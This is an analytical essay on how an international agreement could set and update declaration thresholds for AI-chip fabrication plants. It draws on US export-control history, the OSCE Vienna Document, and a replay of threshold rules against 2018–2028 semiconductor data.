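Suppose an agreement between two states, X and Y, covers every plant that makes more than 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. X has several plants just above that level and wants to raise the threshold to 100,000, while Y wants to keep it at 50,000. We can compare defaults by counting one point of loss to a state for every 1,000 H100-equivalents between the resulting threshold and the one it prefers.

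If the duty to declare lapses, each state stops receiving declarations about the other's plants. In this example, Y would lose 100 points as a result. X might lose 60, or only 10 if it can learn most of what it wants about Y's plants in other ways.

| After failed talks | X's loss | Y's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The old number, 50,000, stays | 50 | 0 |
| A preset step raises it to 80,000 | 20 | 30 |
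| The technical body's last recommendation, 70,000, applies for a year | 30 in that year | 20 in that year |
| The duty lapses and X values Y's declarations | 60 | 100 |
| The duty lapses and X hardly values them | 10 | 100 |

If the old number stays when no change is agreed, Y gets everything it wants by refusing to negotiate. Any increase makes Y worse off, so X has to offer something other than a compromise on the number, such as money for more inspectors. If the number instead rises to a preset 80,000, X can refuse anything lower, and Y has to offer something in return for a smaller increase.

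A lapse puts pressure on both states, but not equally. If X would lose 60 points from a lapse, both states would prefer any threshold between 50,000 and 100,000 to losing the declarations. If X would lose only 10, it can reject any threshold below 90,000. Y will probably give in, because it would lose only 50 points from a threshold of 100,000, which is less than it would lose from a lapse. X therefore has a reason to pretend that a lapse matters little to it, but if Y didn't believe this and held out, both would lose the declarations.

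If the technical body's last recommendation applies when the states can't agree on a change, both states will lobby the body before talks begin, and Y may hold back data so that the body can't recommend anything. If the threshold returns to 50,000 at the end of the year, Y only has to wait. But if the body can renew its figure indefinitely, it in effect sets the threshold itself. Thirty-day emergency changes carry the same risk. One renewal, supported by new evidence, might be a reasonable limit.

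The advantage shifts to X when Y wants a lower threshold. If better algorithms made a threshold of 50,000 too high and Y asked for 25,000, X could keep the old number by refusing. Keeping the old number favours whichever state wants no change, which may be a different state at each review.

### When a missed deadline ends a control

The United States once changed a default because officials were taking too long to make decisions. From 1977, Congress told the government not to control exports of goods that the Soviet bloc could freely buy elsewhere, unless national security required controls. The Commerce Department was supposed to decide within 90 days whether such "foreign availability" existed. GAO found in 1988 that Commerce's nine completed cases had taken an average of 16 months, and that some open cases had run for up to 47 months.

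Part of the delay came from gathering evidence. GAO also thought Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding when the Defense Department disagreed, though Commerce denied this. Commerce officials said Defense often disputed findings that foreign goods were available but had never disputed a finding that they were unavailable. Exporters still needed a licence while a case was open, so delay gave Defense much of what it wanted.

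Congress responded by making some controls end when officials missed a deadline. The amended Act, in *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*, contains several versions:

- After an exporter claims foreign availability, Commerce has four months to decide and one more to publish its response. If it misses the publication deadline, it can no longer require a licence for those goods.
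- If the president keeps a control despite foreign availability, he must negotiate with the supplying countries. The control ends after six months if the foreign supply continues. He can add twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress and that ending the control would harm national security.
- For exports outside the Soviet bloc and other controlled countries, a separate procedure gives Commerce 30 days to publish a finding. If it misses that deadline, the goods qualify for a fast licence, which normally takes effect 20 working days after the exporter applies unless Commerce rejects the buyer.
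- For some less sensitive goods, an exporter can complain that Commerce has not reviewed an item for a year. Commerce then has 90 days to finish a review, or the item comes off the control list.

The 30-day rule did not free goods completely, since exporters still had to apply for a licence. But under all four rules, delay no longer helped officials who wanted to keep a control, because they had to win the argument before the deadline.

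A similar rule in a chip agreement could exempt a plant merely because the inspectorate was short of staff. In May 1987, Commerce's foreign availability office had 19 people for 26 authorised posts, and two months later it had 26 unfinished assessments. Under the first two rules, once Commerce could no longer require a licence for a product, it also couldn't require one for similar products with equal or lower performance. If the parties copied this, a late decision about one 14 nm plant could exempt every plant with an older process.

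A state could also cause the delay by withholding evidence. Commerce and Defense each accused the other of doing this, and a state that wants to exempt a plant controls most of the evidence about it. The time limit should therefore start only when inspectors have the data they asked for.

Officials had deadlines but no clear standard for their decisions. Three years after GAO's study, the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) still called the procedure "seriously flawed". Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition, so each agency interpreted them to suit itself. A chip agreement that exempts plants making no "significant quantity" of AI chips would have the same problem unless it defined that quantity with a number.

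A default in one country's law doesn't bind its allies either. The first product that Commerce released for foreign availability was the automatic wafer saw, a machine that cuts finished wafers into dies. Commerce published its finding in July 1986 but needed eight more months to get agreement from COCOM, Wassenaar's predecessor, and lift the licence requirement for sales to the Soviet bloc.

When the US Export Administration Act expired in 1994, the president kept its regulations in force under emergency powers, as presidents had done before (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Nobody would have such powers over an international agreement. If the duty to declare chip plants lapsed, a state could keep declaring them voluntarily, but it would have little reason to do so once its rival stopped.

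### The Vienna Document since 2011

The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency measures, is more like a chip agreement because it requires states to report activity above a threshold. It is a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under its main thresholds, a state must notify the others at least 42 days before a land exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces (Shakirov, 2019, *The Future of the Vienna Document*).

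The states had lowered the threshold before. Their first agreement, in 1975, required notice only for exercises of 25,000 or more troops, according to the OSCE. They adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 and reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 version provided for a new edition every five years, but attempts to agree on one failed in 2016 and 2021, and the states appear not to have adopted one since.

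By then the thresholds needed updating. The OSCE gave two reasons: there were new capabilities such as drones, and forces were smaller but had more powerful equipment, which called for lower thresholds. Better algorithms create a similar problem for chip plant thresholds.

States could also keep their exercises below the old thresholds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that NATO members complained that Russia divided large exercises into parts, each under the 13,000-troop level for inviting observers. Russia also held snap exercises, which need no advance notice if the troops themselves get none. For its 2021 Zapad exercise, Russia told the other states that no more than 6,400 troops would be under a single operational command, while senior Russian officials publicly gave a total of about 200,000 people. The Security and Human Rights Monitor considers that Russia kept to the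 letter of the document on snap exercises and observers, so Western officials generally complained of loopholes rather than violations.

In 2019, 34 states proposed lower thresholds and more information about snap exercises, but Russia refused to discuss the package. The October 2021 meeting on a new edition had the much smaller task of combining the 2011 text with changes that all the states had already adopted separately. It lasted 50 minutes and ended without agreement, according to the minutes, the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021).

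Britain accused Russia of breaking its obligation to reissue the document. Russia replied that the words "as appropriate" made the relevant paragraph a recommendation. It also said that a new edition would falsely suggest that all was well, and that it would consider modernising the document only if NATO gave up its policy of containing Russia. A chip agreement should avoid "as appropriate". But even a firm duty to hold a review doesn't guarantee a decision, so the agreement still needs a default for when the parties don't agree on a change.

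In Vienna, the old text stayed in force by default, together with the separately adopted changes. This suited Russia, which wanted to disclose less than the lower thresholds would have required. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, Russia had itself proposed updates several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

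Keeping the old text did preserve some transparency. In 2021, five years after the first failed reissue, Russia let Swiss inspectors visit two regions near Ukraine. Early in 2022, shortly before its full-scale invasion, it announced that it would stop hosting inspections, citing COVID-19. It then withheld its military data for 2023. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes Russia's explanation that its data would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had suspended its own commitments towards Russia. Fifty other states had supplied their data by February 2023, and four more were late. By December 2024, Zagorski (2024) described the Vienna Document as not operational amid the war.

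The war explains this collapse much better than the outdated thresholds do. If the duties had lapsed after the failed reissue in 2016, the other states would have lost six years of exchanges. The threat of a lapse might have made Russia more flexible, but Russia seems to have valued the exchanges less than its neighbours did, so its neighbours would probably have had to make most of the concessions, as Y does when X hardly cares about its declarations.

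### Which mistake is easier to undo

The five-plant example gives a rough idea of the consequences of each mistake. Suppose the right threshold is 14 nm and a deadlock lasts two years.

| Threshold during the deadlock | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| 28 nm, too low | 400 inspector-days on plant D, which makes no AI chips |
| 7 nm, too high | 100,000 H100-equivalents from plant C go undeclared |
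| No duty to declare | 16.7 million H100-equivalents from plants A, B and C go undeclared |

The parties can stop inspecting plant D as soon as they agree on a better threshold, but they can't easily find 100,000 H100-equivalents that left plant C two years earlier. Inspectors could reconstruct some of plant C's output from sales records and machine logs, if the owner had kept them.

Over-capture can do harm that is just as permanent, by revealing to a competitor's government how many working dies plant D gets from a wafer. The parties can reduce this risk by asking for less information from plants that don't make AI chips, but they can't eliminate it.

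An outdated threshold can also come to cover so many sites that inspectors no longer check any of them properly. In 1991, American agencies still treated a computer that did 100 million calculations a second as a supercomputer, although experts expected desktop machines to pass that level within the year. The National Academies subpanel warned that the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Chip plants take years to build, so their numbers can't grow as fast, and an outdated threshold should stay workable for longer. But owners and governments may become less willing to comply if most declarations seem pointless.

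The subpanel wanted controls on computers to expire automatically, after two years for a computer costing $4,000 or less and perhaps ten years for one costing $1 million or more. Government agencies could appeal. The subpanel rejected automatic expiry for equipment that makes computer parts, because that equipment stays useful for much longer. Companies still need older components, and a country that has the equipment can build up its own production. The same reasoning applies to chip plants and is a strong argument against letting declarations lapse on a fixed date.

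If a review ends without agreement, the safest default is probably to keep the old threshold. After a second failed review, the technical body's last recommendation could apply for a year, within limits that the parties accepted when they signed. A party could then delay a justified increase but not prevent it forever, and no party could win an exemption just by refusing to negotiate. If the body had made no recommendation, the old threshold would stay.

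X may object that this still favours Y for the first few years. X could ask for a higher starting number in return, which would be fairer than threatening to let the whole duty lapse.

### Moving plants in and out of declaration

If a default lowers the threshold, sixty days' notice should be enough, as it would be for a decision by the technical body. If the default is a preset step, the notice period can start on the date of the failed review, since everyone already knows the new threshold.

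Inspectors may need longer. If a lower threshold brings in ten plants and each full inspection takes 200 inspector-days, the first year's work comes to 2,000 inspector-days. Light checks of 50 inspector-days each would take 500. Owners could therefore declare each plant's location, best process and yearly output on the first day, and inspectors could use this information to decide which plants to visit first. Owners should also declare what each plant made during the notice period, because a plant that makes 50,000 H100-equivalents a year can produce about 8,200 in sixty days, and more if the owner speeds up production.

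Contracts are a harder problem, because a foundry may have promised its customers secrecy. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that when the president imposed new export controls for foreign policy reasons, American law let exporters fulfil contracts signed before he announced his intention, except in serious cases such as a breach of the peace. This cut-off kept companies from signing new contracts after the announcement to avoid the controls.

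A full exemption for existing contracts would leave too large a gap in a chip agreement, because a plant could keep its main customers' orders secret for years. The plant's owner could instead declare total output immediately and have a year to renegotiate contracts before naming customers. Contracts signed after the announcement would get no extra time.

When a higher threshold exempts a plant, its owner should still have some reporting duties at least until two further reviews have confirmed the threshold. The owner could send a one-page statement each year giving the plant's most advanced process, its total output and whether it made any AI chips. The owner would also keep production records and report any change that could bring the plant back into AI chip production, such as new lithography machines. If the increase turns out to be a mistake, inspectors can use the records to work out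 most of what they missed.

This removes some of the relief the increase was meant to provide, but a one-page statement is still far less work than a 200-day inspection. It also doesn't have to reveal how many working dies the plant gets from a wafer. If an owner refuses to send it, the plant should return to full declaration without a new vote, because otherwise the owner's government could block the remedy.

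## Testing the rules on the same years of chip production

Before signing, the parties can test an updating clause on past years. They pick a starting date, apply the clause year by year and list the plants that states would have had to declare. For each decision, they should use only what people knew at the time. Reviewers in 2020 could not have known how many AI chips a Chinese 7 nm plant would be making five years later, so their simulated decisions must not rely on that number.

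The four rules compared here all start at 16/14 nm at the end of 2018:

- The fixed threshold stays at 16/14 nm.
- The scheduled threshold moves up one node every three years.
- The pegged threshold stays two generations behind the leading node. The count treats 10 nm as a generation and A16 as part of the 2 nm generation.
- The reviewed threshold depends on experts who meet at the end of every second year and choose whatever the peg would give on that day. Their choice takes effect two years later.

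The reviewers use the same standard as the peg, so any difference between those two rules comes only from delay. The replay can't start much earlier than 2018. In 2016, the node two generations behind the leading one was still 28 or 20 nm, depending on whether that year's first 10 nm chips counted, so the peg would have started at a different threshold.

| End of | Fixed | Scheduled | Pegged | Reviewed |
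|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16/14 nm (11 sites) | 16/14 nm (11) | 16/14 nm (11) | 16/14 nm (11) |
| 2022 | 16/14 nm (14) | 10 nm (9) | 7 nm (9) | 10 nm (9) |
| 2025 | 16/14 nm (16) | 7 nm (12) | 5 nm (9) | 7 nm (12) |
| 2028 | 16/14 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm |

The 2028 row assumes TSMC starts A14 on time. In 2022 the three moving rules gave two different thresholds but covered the same nine sites, because no site's best process was called 10 nm. If inspectors had counted Intel 7 under its old name of 10 nm, the peg would have covered only six sites.

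### How many sites and how many wafers

There seems to be no free yearly data on wafer capacity by node for 2016 to 2023, so the table instead counts logic sites, treating all of one company's fabs in one area as one site. The count relies on manufacturers' announcements. Years in brackets show when a site first reached 16/14 nm or better, if that was after 2018.

| Best process at end of 2025 | Sites |
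|---|---|
| 5 nm or better | TSMC in Hsinchu, Tainan, Kaohsiung (2025) and Arizona (2024); Samsung in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek (2021); Intel in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland |
| 7 nm | TSMC in Taichung; SMIC in Shanghai (2019); Intel in Kiryat Gat (2020) |
| 16/14 nm | TSMC in Nanjing; Samsung in Austin; GlobalFoundries in Malta, New York; UMC in Tainan |

The totals could be off by two or three. For example, SMIC, China's largest foundry, may also run 7 nm lines in Beijing and Shenzhen.

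Even so, the fixed threshold seems to need less inspection work than one might expect. At 200 inspector-days a site, it would have required 3,200 inspector-days a year at the end of 2025, compared with 1,800 for the peg. The number of sites above 16/14 nm grew by about 5.5 percent a year, enough to double roughly every 13 years. At that rate, an inspectorate able to handle 20 sites would have enough staff for about four more years. SEMI (2022), the chip industry's equipment and manufacturing association, projected a similar growth rate for all fabs that use 300 mm wafers, from 153 at the end of 2021 to more than 200 by 2026.

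But sites are getting bigger, and one with ten fabs, as TSMC plans in Arizona, will take more than 200 days to inspect. Capacity figures show this growth better, at least for recent years. SEMI (2025) gives these figures in thousands of wafers a month, and everything after 2024 was a forecast when it published them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm and below | 850 | 982 | 1,160 | 1,400 |
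| 2 nm and below | Not given | Under 200 | Not given | Over 500 |

In 2028 the fixed threshold would therefore cover more than 1.4 million wafers a month. The other three rules would cover between 500,000 and 1.4 million. The 3 nm threshold may not be near the bottom of that range, because TrendForce (2026) expects 3 nm to have more capacity than any other node except 28 nm by 2027.

For 16/14 nm, the only available figure is a share of capacity. TrendForce's *China’s Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) puts processes of 16 nm and below at about 30 percent of foundry capacity in every year from 2023 to 2027. The share hardly changes because foundries, especially Chinese ones, are also adding a lot of capacity for older processes. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more wafers each year but roughly the same share of foundry capacity.

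The drafters must also write "logic" into the threshold so that it excludes memory chips. According to EMSNow's *Wafer Capacity by Feature Size Shows Strongest Growth at <10nm*, the research firm IC Insights expected 48 percent of the world's wafer capacity to be below 20 nm at the end of 2020, but that figure included memory. An earlier edition of the firm's report, also covered by EMSNow, found that about half of Taiwan's capacity between 10 and 20 nm was used for DRAM, and that nearly all of South Korea's and Japan's was used for memory.

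### How much of the declared output is AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the world's output of 3 and 5 nm wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up to include other manufacturers. Its quarterly figures add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 7 percent of these wafers in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. Another Epoch AI estimate, which assumes a longer gap between making a die and shipping the chip, gives 12 percent for 2025.

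The pegged threshold moved to 5 nm in late 2025. If the 5 nm threshold had applied all year, its over-capture would have been about 88 to 90 percent. The true figure may be slightly lower, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out smaller designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. It may also be higher, because a state that declares a whole site would include the older production lines there.

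At 7 nm, the threshold under the scheduled and reviewed rules, the sources agree much less. Ten percent of Epoch's 2025 output is about 32,000 AI wafers a month. Set against SEMI's 982,000 wafers of capacity, this gives an over-capture of 97 percent. A low estimate takes more steps:

1. TSMC earned 14 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue at 7 nm and 36 percent at 5 nm, according to TSMC's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. If a 7 nm wafer costs $10,000, an assumption, TSMC sold about 123,000 of them a month.
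2. Epoch's 319,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm, TSMC's 123,000 and a high estimate of 50,000 for SMIC add up to about 492,000.
3. If AI designers used 12 percent of the 3 and 5 nm wafers, and every SMIC wafer was for AI chips, AI accounts for about 88,000.

Over-capture is then 82 percent. The low estimate leaves out most of Intel's and Samsung's 7 nm production, so the true figure is probably closer to the high estimate. There are too few data to estimate over-capture for the fixed threshold, but it must cover some plants with almost no connection to AI. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes about 20,000 wafers a month at 16/12 nm, and TrendForce reports that TSMC's Chinese fabs serve customers for car chips, microcontrollers and power management.

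A threshold on packaging plants would have separated AI chips from other production far better than any of these. Epoch estimates that the same four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, so over-capture would have been 13 percent or less. They also bought about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. A year earlier their share of HBM was about 66 percent, which made it a less reliable sign of AI production, although stockpiling by Chinese firms before American export controls probably explains part of the rest.

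Over-capture at the newest nodes is also likely to fall. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as AI designers move to 3 nm and phone makers leave for 2 nm. These figures include ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers, so they are not comparable with Epoch's 10 percent. Still, AI chips are now pushing phone chips out at 3 nm, whereas the usual worry about an ageing threshold is that ordinary products will fill the plants above it.

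### A 7 nm plant in China

The replay so far contains no unexpected events. The first shock is a real case in which a large Chinese producer makes AI chips at 7 nm while the leading node has moved on to 2 nm.

According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, so Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's AI chips have no other domestic source. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

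Nobody outside China seems to know how large its leading-edge chip output is. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm, and a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC approaches 50,000 a month in 2025. The bank UBS estimates that China can make 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in total at 28 nm and below, which fits the lower figure better.

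Computing power is the more useful unit for measuring under-capture. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100-equivalents from NVIDIA, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. If SMIC made all of Huawei's chips, a threshold that exempted it would have an under-capture of about 3 percent. At that quarter's rate, this is roughly 528,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than ten times the output the parties considered worrying in the five-plant example. The figure leaves out Cambricon and other small designers, but some Huawei chips may contain dies that TSMC made earlier, which would lower SMIC's share.

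The peg exempts a 7 nm plant from late 2025, just when the parties would most want to know about it. The schedule exempts it from the end of 2027. Under the review rule, the formula would lead the 2026 meeting to choose 5 nm, starting at the end of 2028. But reviewers who can see what SMIC makes can leave the threshold at 7 nm, which the schedule and the peg don't allow. The fixed threshold covers the plant throughout.

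The result depends on what people call SMIC's newest process. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with it. The analysis classes the process as third-generation 7 nm, but some of its metal lines are closer together than those in a chip made with Intel's 18A process. If the parties called it 5 nm, the Shanghai site would stay above the scheduled threshold through 2028 and above the pegged one until A14 arrives. China would therefore have a good reason to argue for the 7 nm label, and its rivals for 5 nm.

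SMIC's output could also grow a lot. Nikkei reports that China aims for 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, which would be two or five times the present output, depending on which estimate of that output is right. But SMIC's co-chief executive has said that some tools the company has bought may not go into production lines in 2026 because supporting equipment is missing. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of Chinese HBM to limit AI chip production until domestic supply grows, so more wafers won't bring a proportional rise in finished chips.

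Under-capture, measured as a ratio, could fall while this output rises. Five times Huawei's late-2025 shipments would be 660,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in Google's chips alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reviewers who looked only at the ratio could conclude that SMIC mattered less each year.

### An invented plant at 14 nm

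The Chinese evidence concerns 7 nm, so testing the starting threshold itself requires a hypothetical plant at 14 nm. The idea isn't far-fetched, since GlobalFoundries used a 14 nm process to make the American designer Groq's first chip, which was built to run AI models. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to match the density of a much more advanced process, although Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip of this kind before 2030.

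Suppose a 14 nm plant starts making 50,000 H100-equivalents a year in January 2023, and reviewers learn of it in time for their 2024 meeting. Suppose also that they keep SMIC covered in 2026. The table shows how much undeclared computing power each rule would allow by the end of 2028. The SMIC estimates are based on Huawei's shipments staying at their late-2025 rate, with SMIC's plant counted as 7 nm.

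| Rule | SMIC at 7 nm | Invented plant at 14 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled | 0.5 million | 300,000 |
| Pegged | 1.6 million | 300,000 |
| Reviewed | 0 | 200,000 |
| Reviewed, but the 2024 review fails | 0 | 300,000 |

The reviewers do better than the schedule or the peg because they can lower the threshold again, but they take four years to do it. The threshold rises too high to cover the plant at the end of 2022, the reviewers notice the plant two years later, and the correction takes effect at the end of 2026. The parties could shorten the two-year delay between decision and effect to 60 days for decisions that lower a threshold. The plant would then go undeclared for a little over two years and make about 108,000 H100-equivalents while undeclared.

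### When one review fails

A failed review in 2024 would have changed nothing without the 14 nm plant, because the leading node was still 3 nm and the reviewers would have left the threshold at 7 nm. With the plant, a failed review delays the update by another two years, and the review rule then does no better than the schedule or the peg.

A failure in 2020 would have had the opposite effect. The threshold would have stayed at 16/14 nm until the end of 2024 instead of rising to 10 nm at the end of 2022. States would have had to declare about five more sites for two years, and inspecting them would have taken about 2,000 inspector-days. But the 14 nm plant would have been one of those sites from its first day until the increase agreed in 2022 took effect, so it would have gone undeclared for two years instead of four.

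The parties could do better still by letting a later review cancel an increase that has not yet taken effect. In the 2020 example, the reviewers at the end of 2024 already have the plant's declarations. If they can cancel the increase due that month, the plant never drops out.

These results assume that the old threshold stays in force when a review fails.

### Changing the assumptions

Small changes in review dates can greatly affect when the threshold moves. TSMC announced volume production at 3 nm on 29 December 2022. Reviewers who met two weeks earlier, and did not count Samsung's small 3 nm output, would have found that 5 nm was still the leading node. They would have kept the threshold at 10 nm, delaying the move to 7 nm from 2024 to 2026.

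The ranking of the schedule and the peg is no more secure. If the schedule had started at the end of 2016, it would have reached 5 nm at the end of 2025 and exempted SMIC at about the same time as the peg. The peg's date also depends on what the agreement counts as a new generation, and when. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates the first 2 nm devices from Intel and Samsung to early 2026 and expects TSMC's in the third quarter. An agreement that waited for a finished TSMC product would have kept 7 nm plants under declaration for most of another year. Counting A16 as a generation would exempt 5 nm plants sooner.

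The fixed threshold does better in both shocks whichever of these dates is used, because it never rises past a plant. Its advantage does depend on the starting number, since a threshold fixed at 5 nm would have missed SMIC from the beginning. Over-capture in 2025 was above 80 percent under every rule, even on assumptions chosen to bring it down. That result covers only one year, and Chiam and colleagues' forecasts for 3 nm are a good reason not to extend it to 2028.

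The wafer totals are much weaker. SEMI's figure for capacity at 7 nm and below grew by about 15 percent in 2025, while Epoch's estimate of output at 3 and 5 nm grew by 53 percent. The two measure different things, and companies can fill existing plants faster than they build new ones. But a threshold indexed to Epoch's estimate would have risen more than three times as fast as one indexed to SEMI's figure.

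In 2020 IC Insights forecast that processes below 10 nm would make up 30 percent of world capacity by 2024. SEMI's figures imply that processes at 7 nm and below made up about 10 percent of 300 mm capacity that year. The two organizations may classify processes differently, but a schedule based on the IC Insights forecast would probably have moved too fast.

The data on under-capture cover the fewest years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* goes back to 2022 for NVIDIA but only to 2024 for most other designers, including Huawei, so there is no good way to calculate how much AI computing power each rule would have missed in its first five years.

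The parties could buy some of the missing data. SEMI sells non-members a database of 424 fabs and production lines, with process nodes, for $7,200 (SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026)). But the OECD, which has worked with data from SEMI and TechInsights, found that neither source splits a fab's capacity by the type of process it runs. Before signing, the parties could ask plant owners for that breakdown in confidence for a single past year, then rerun the replay with the actual figures.
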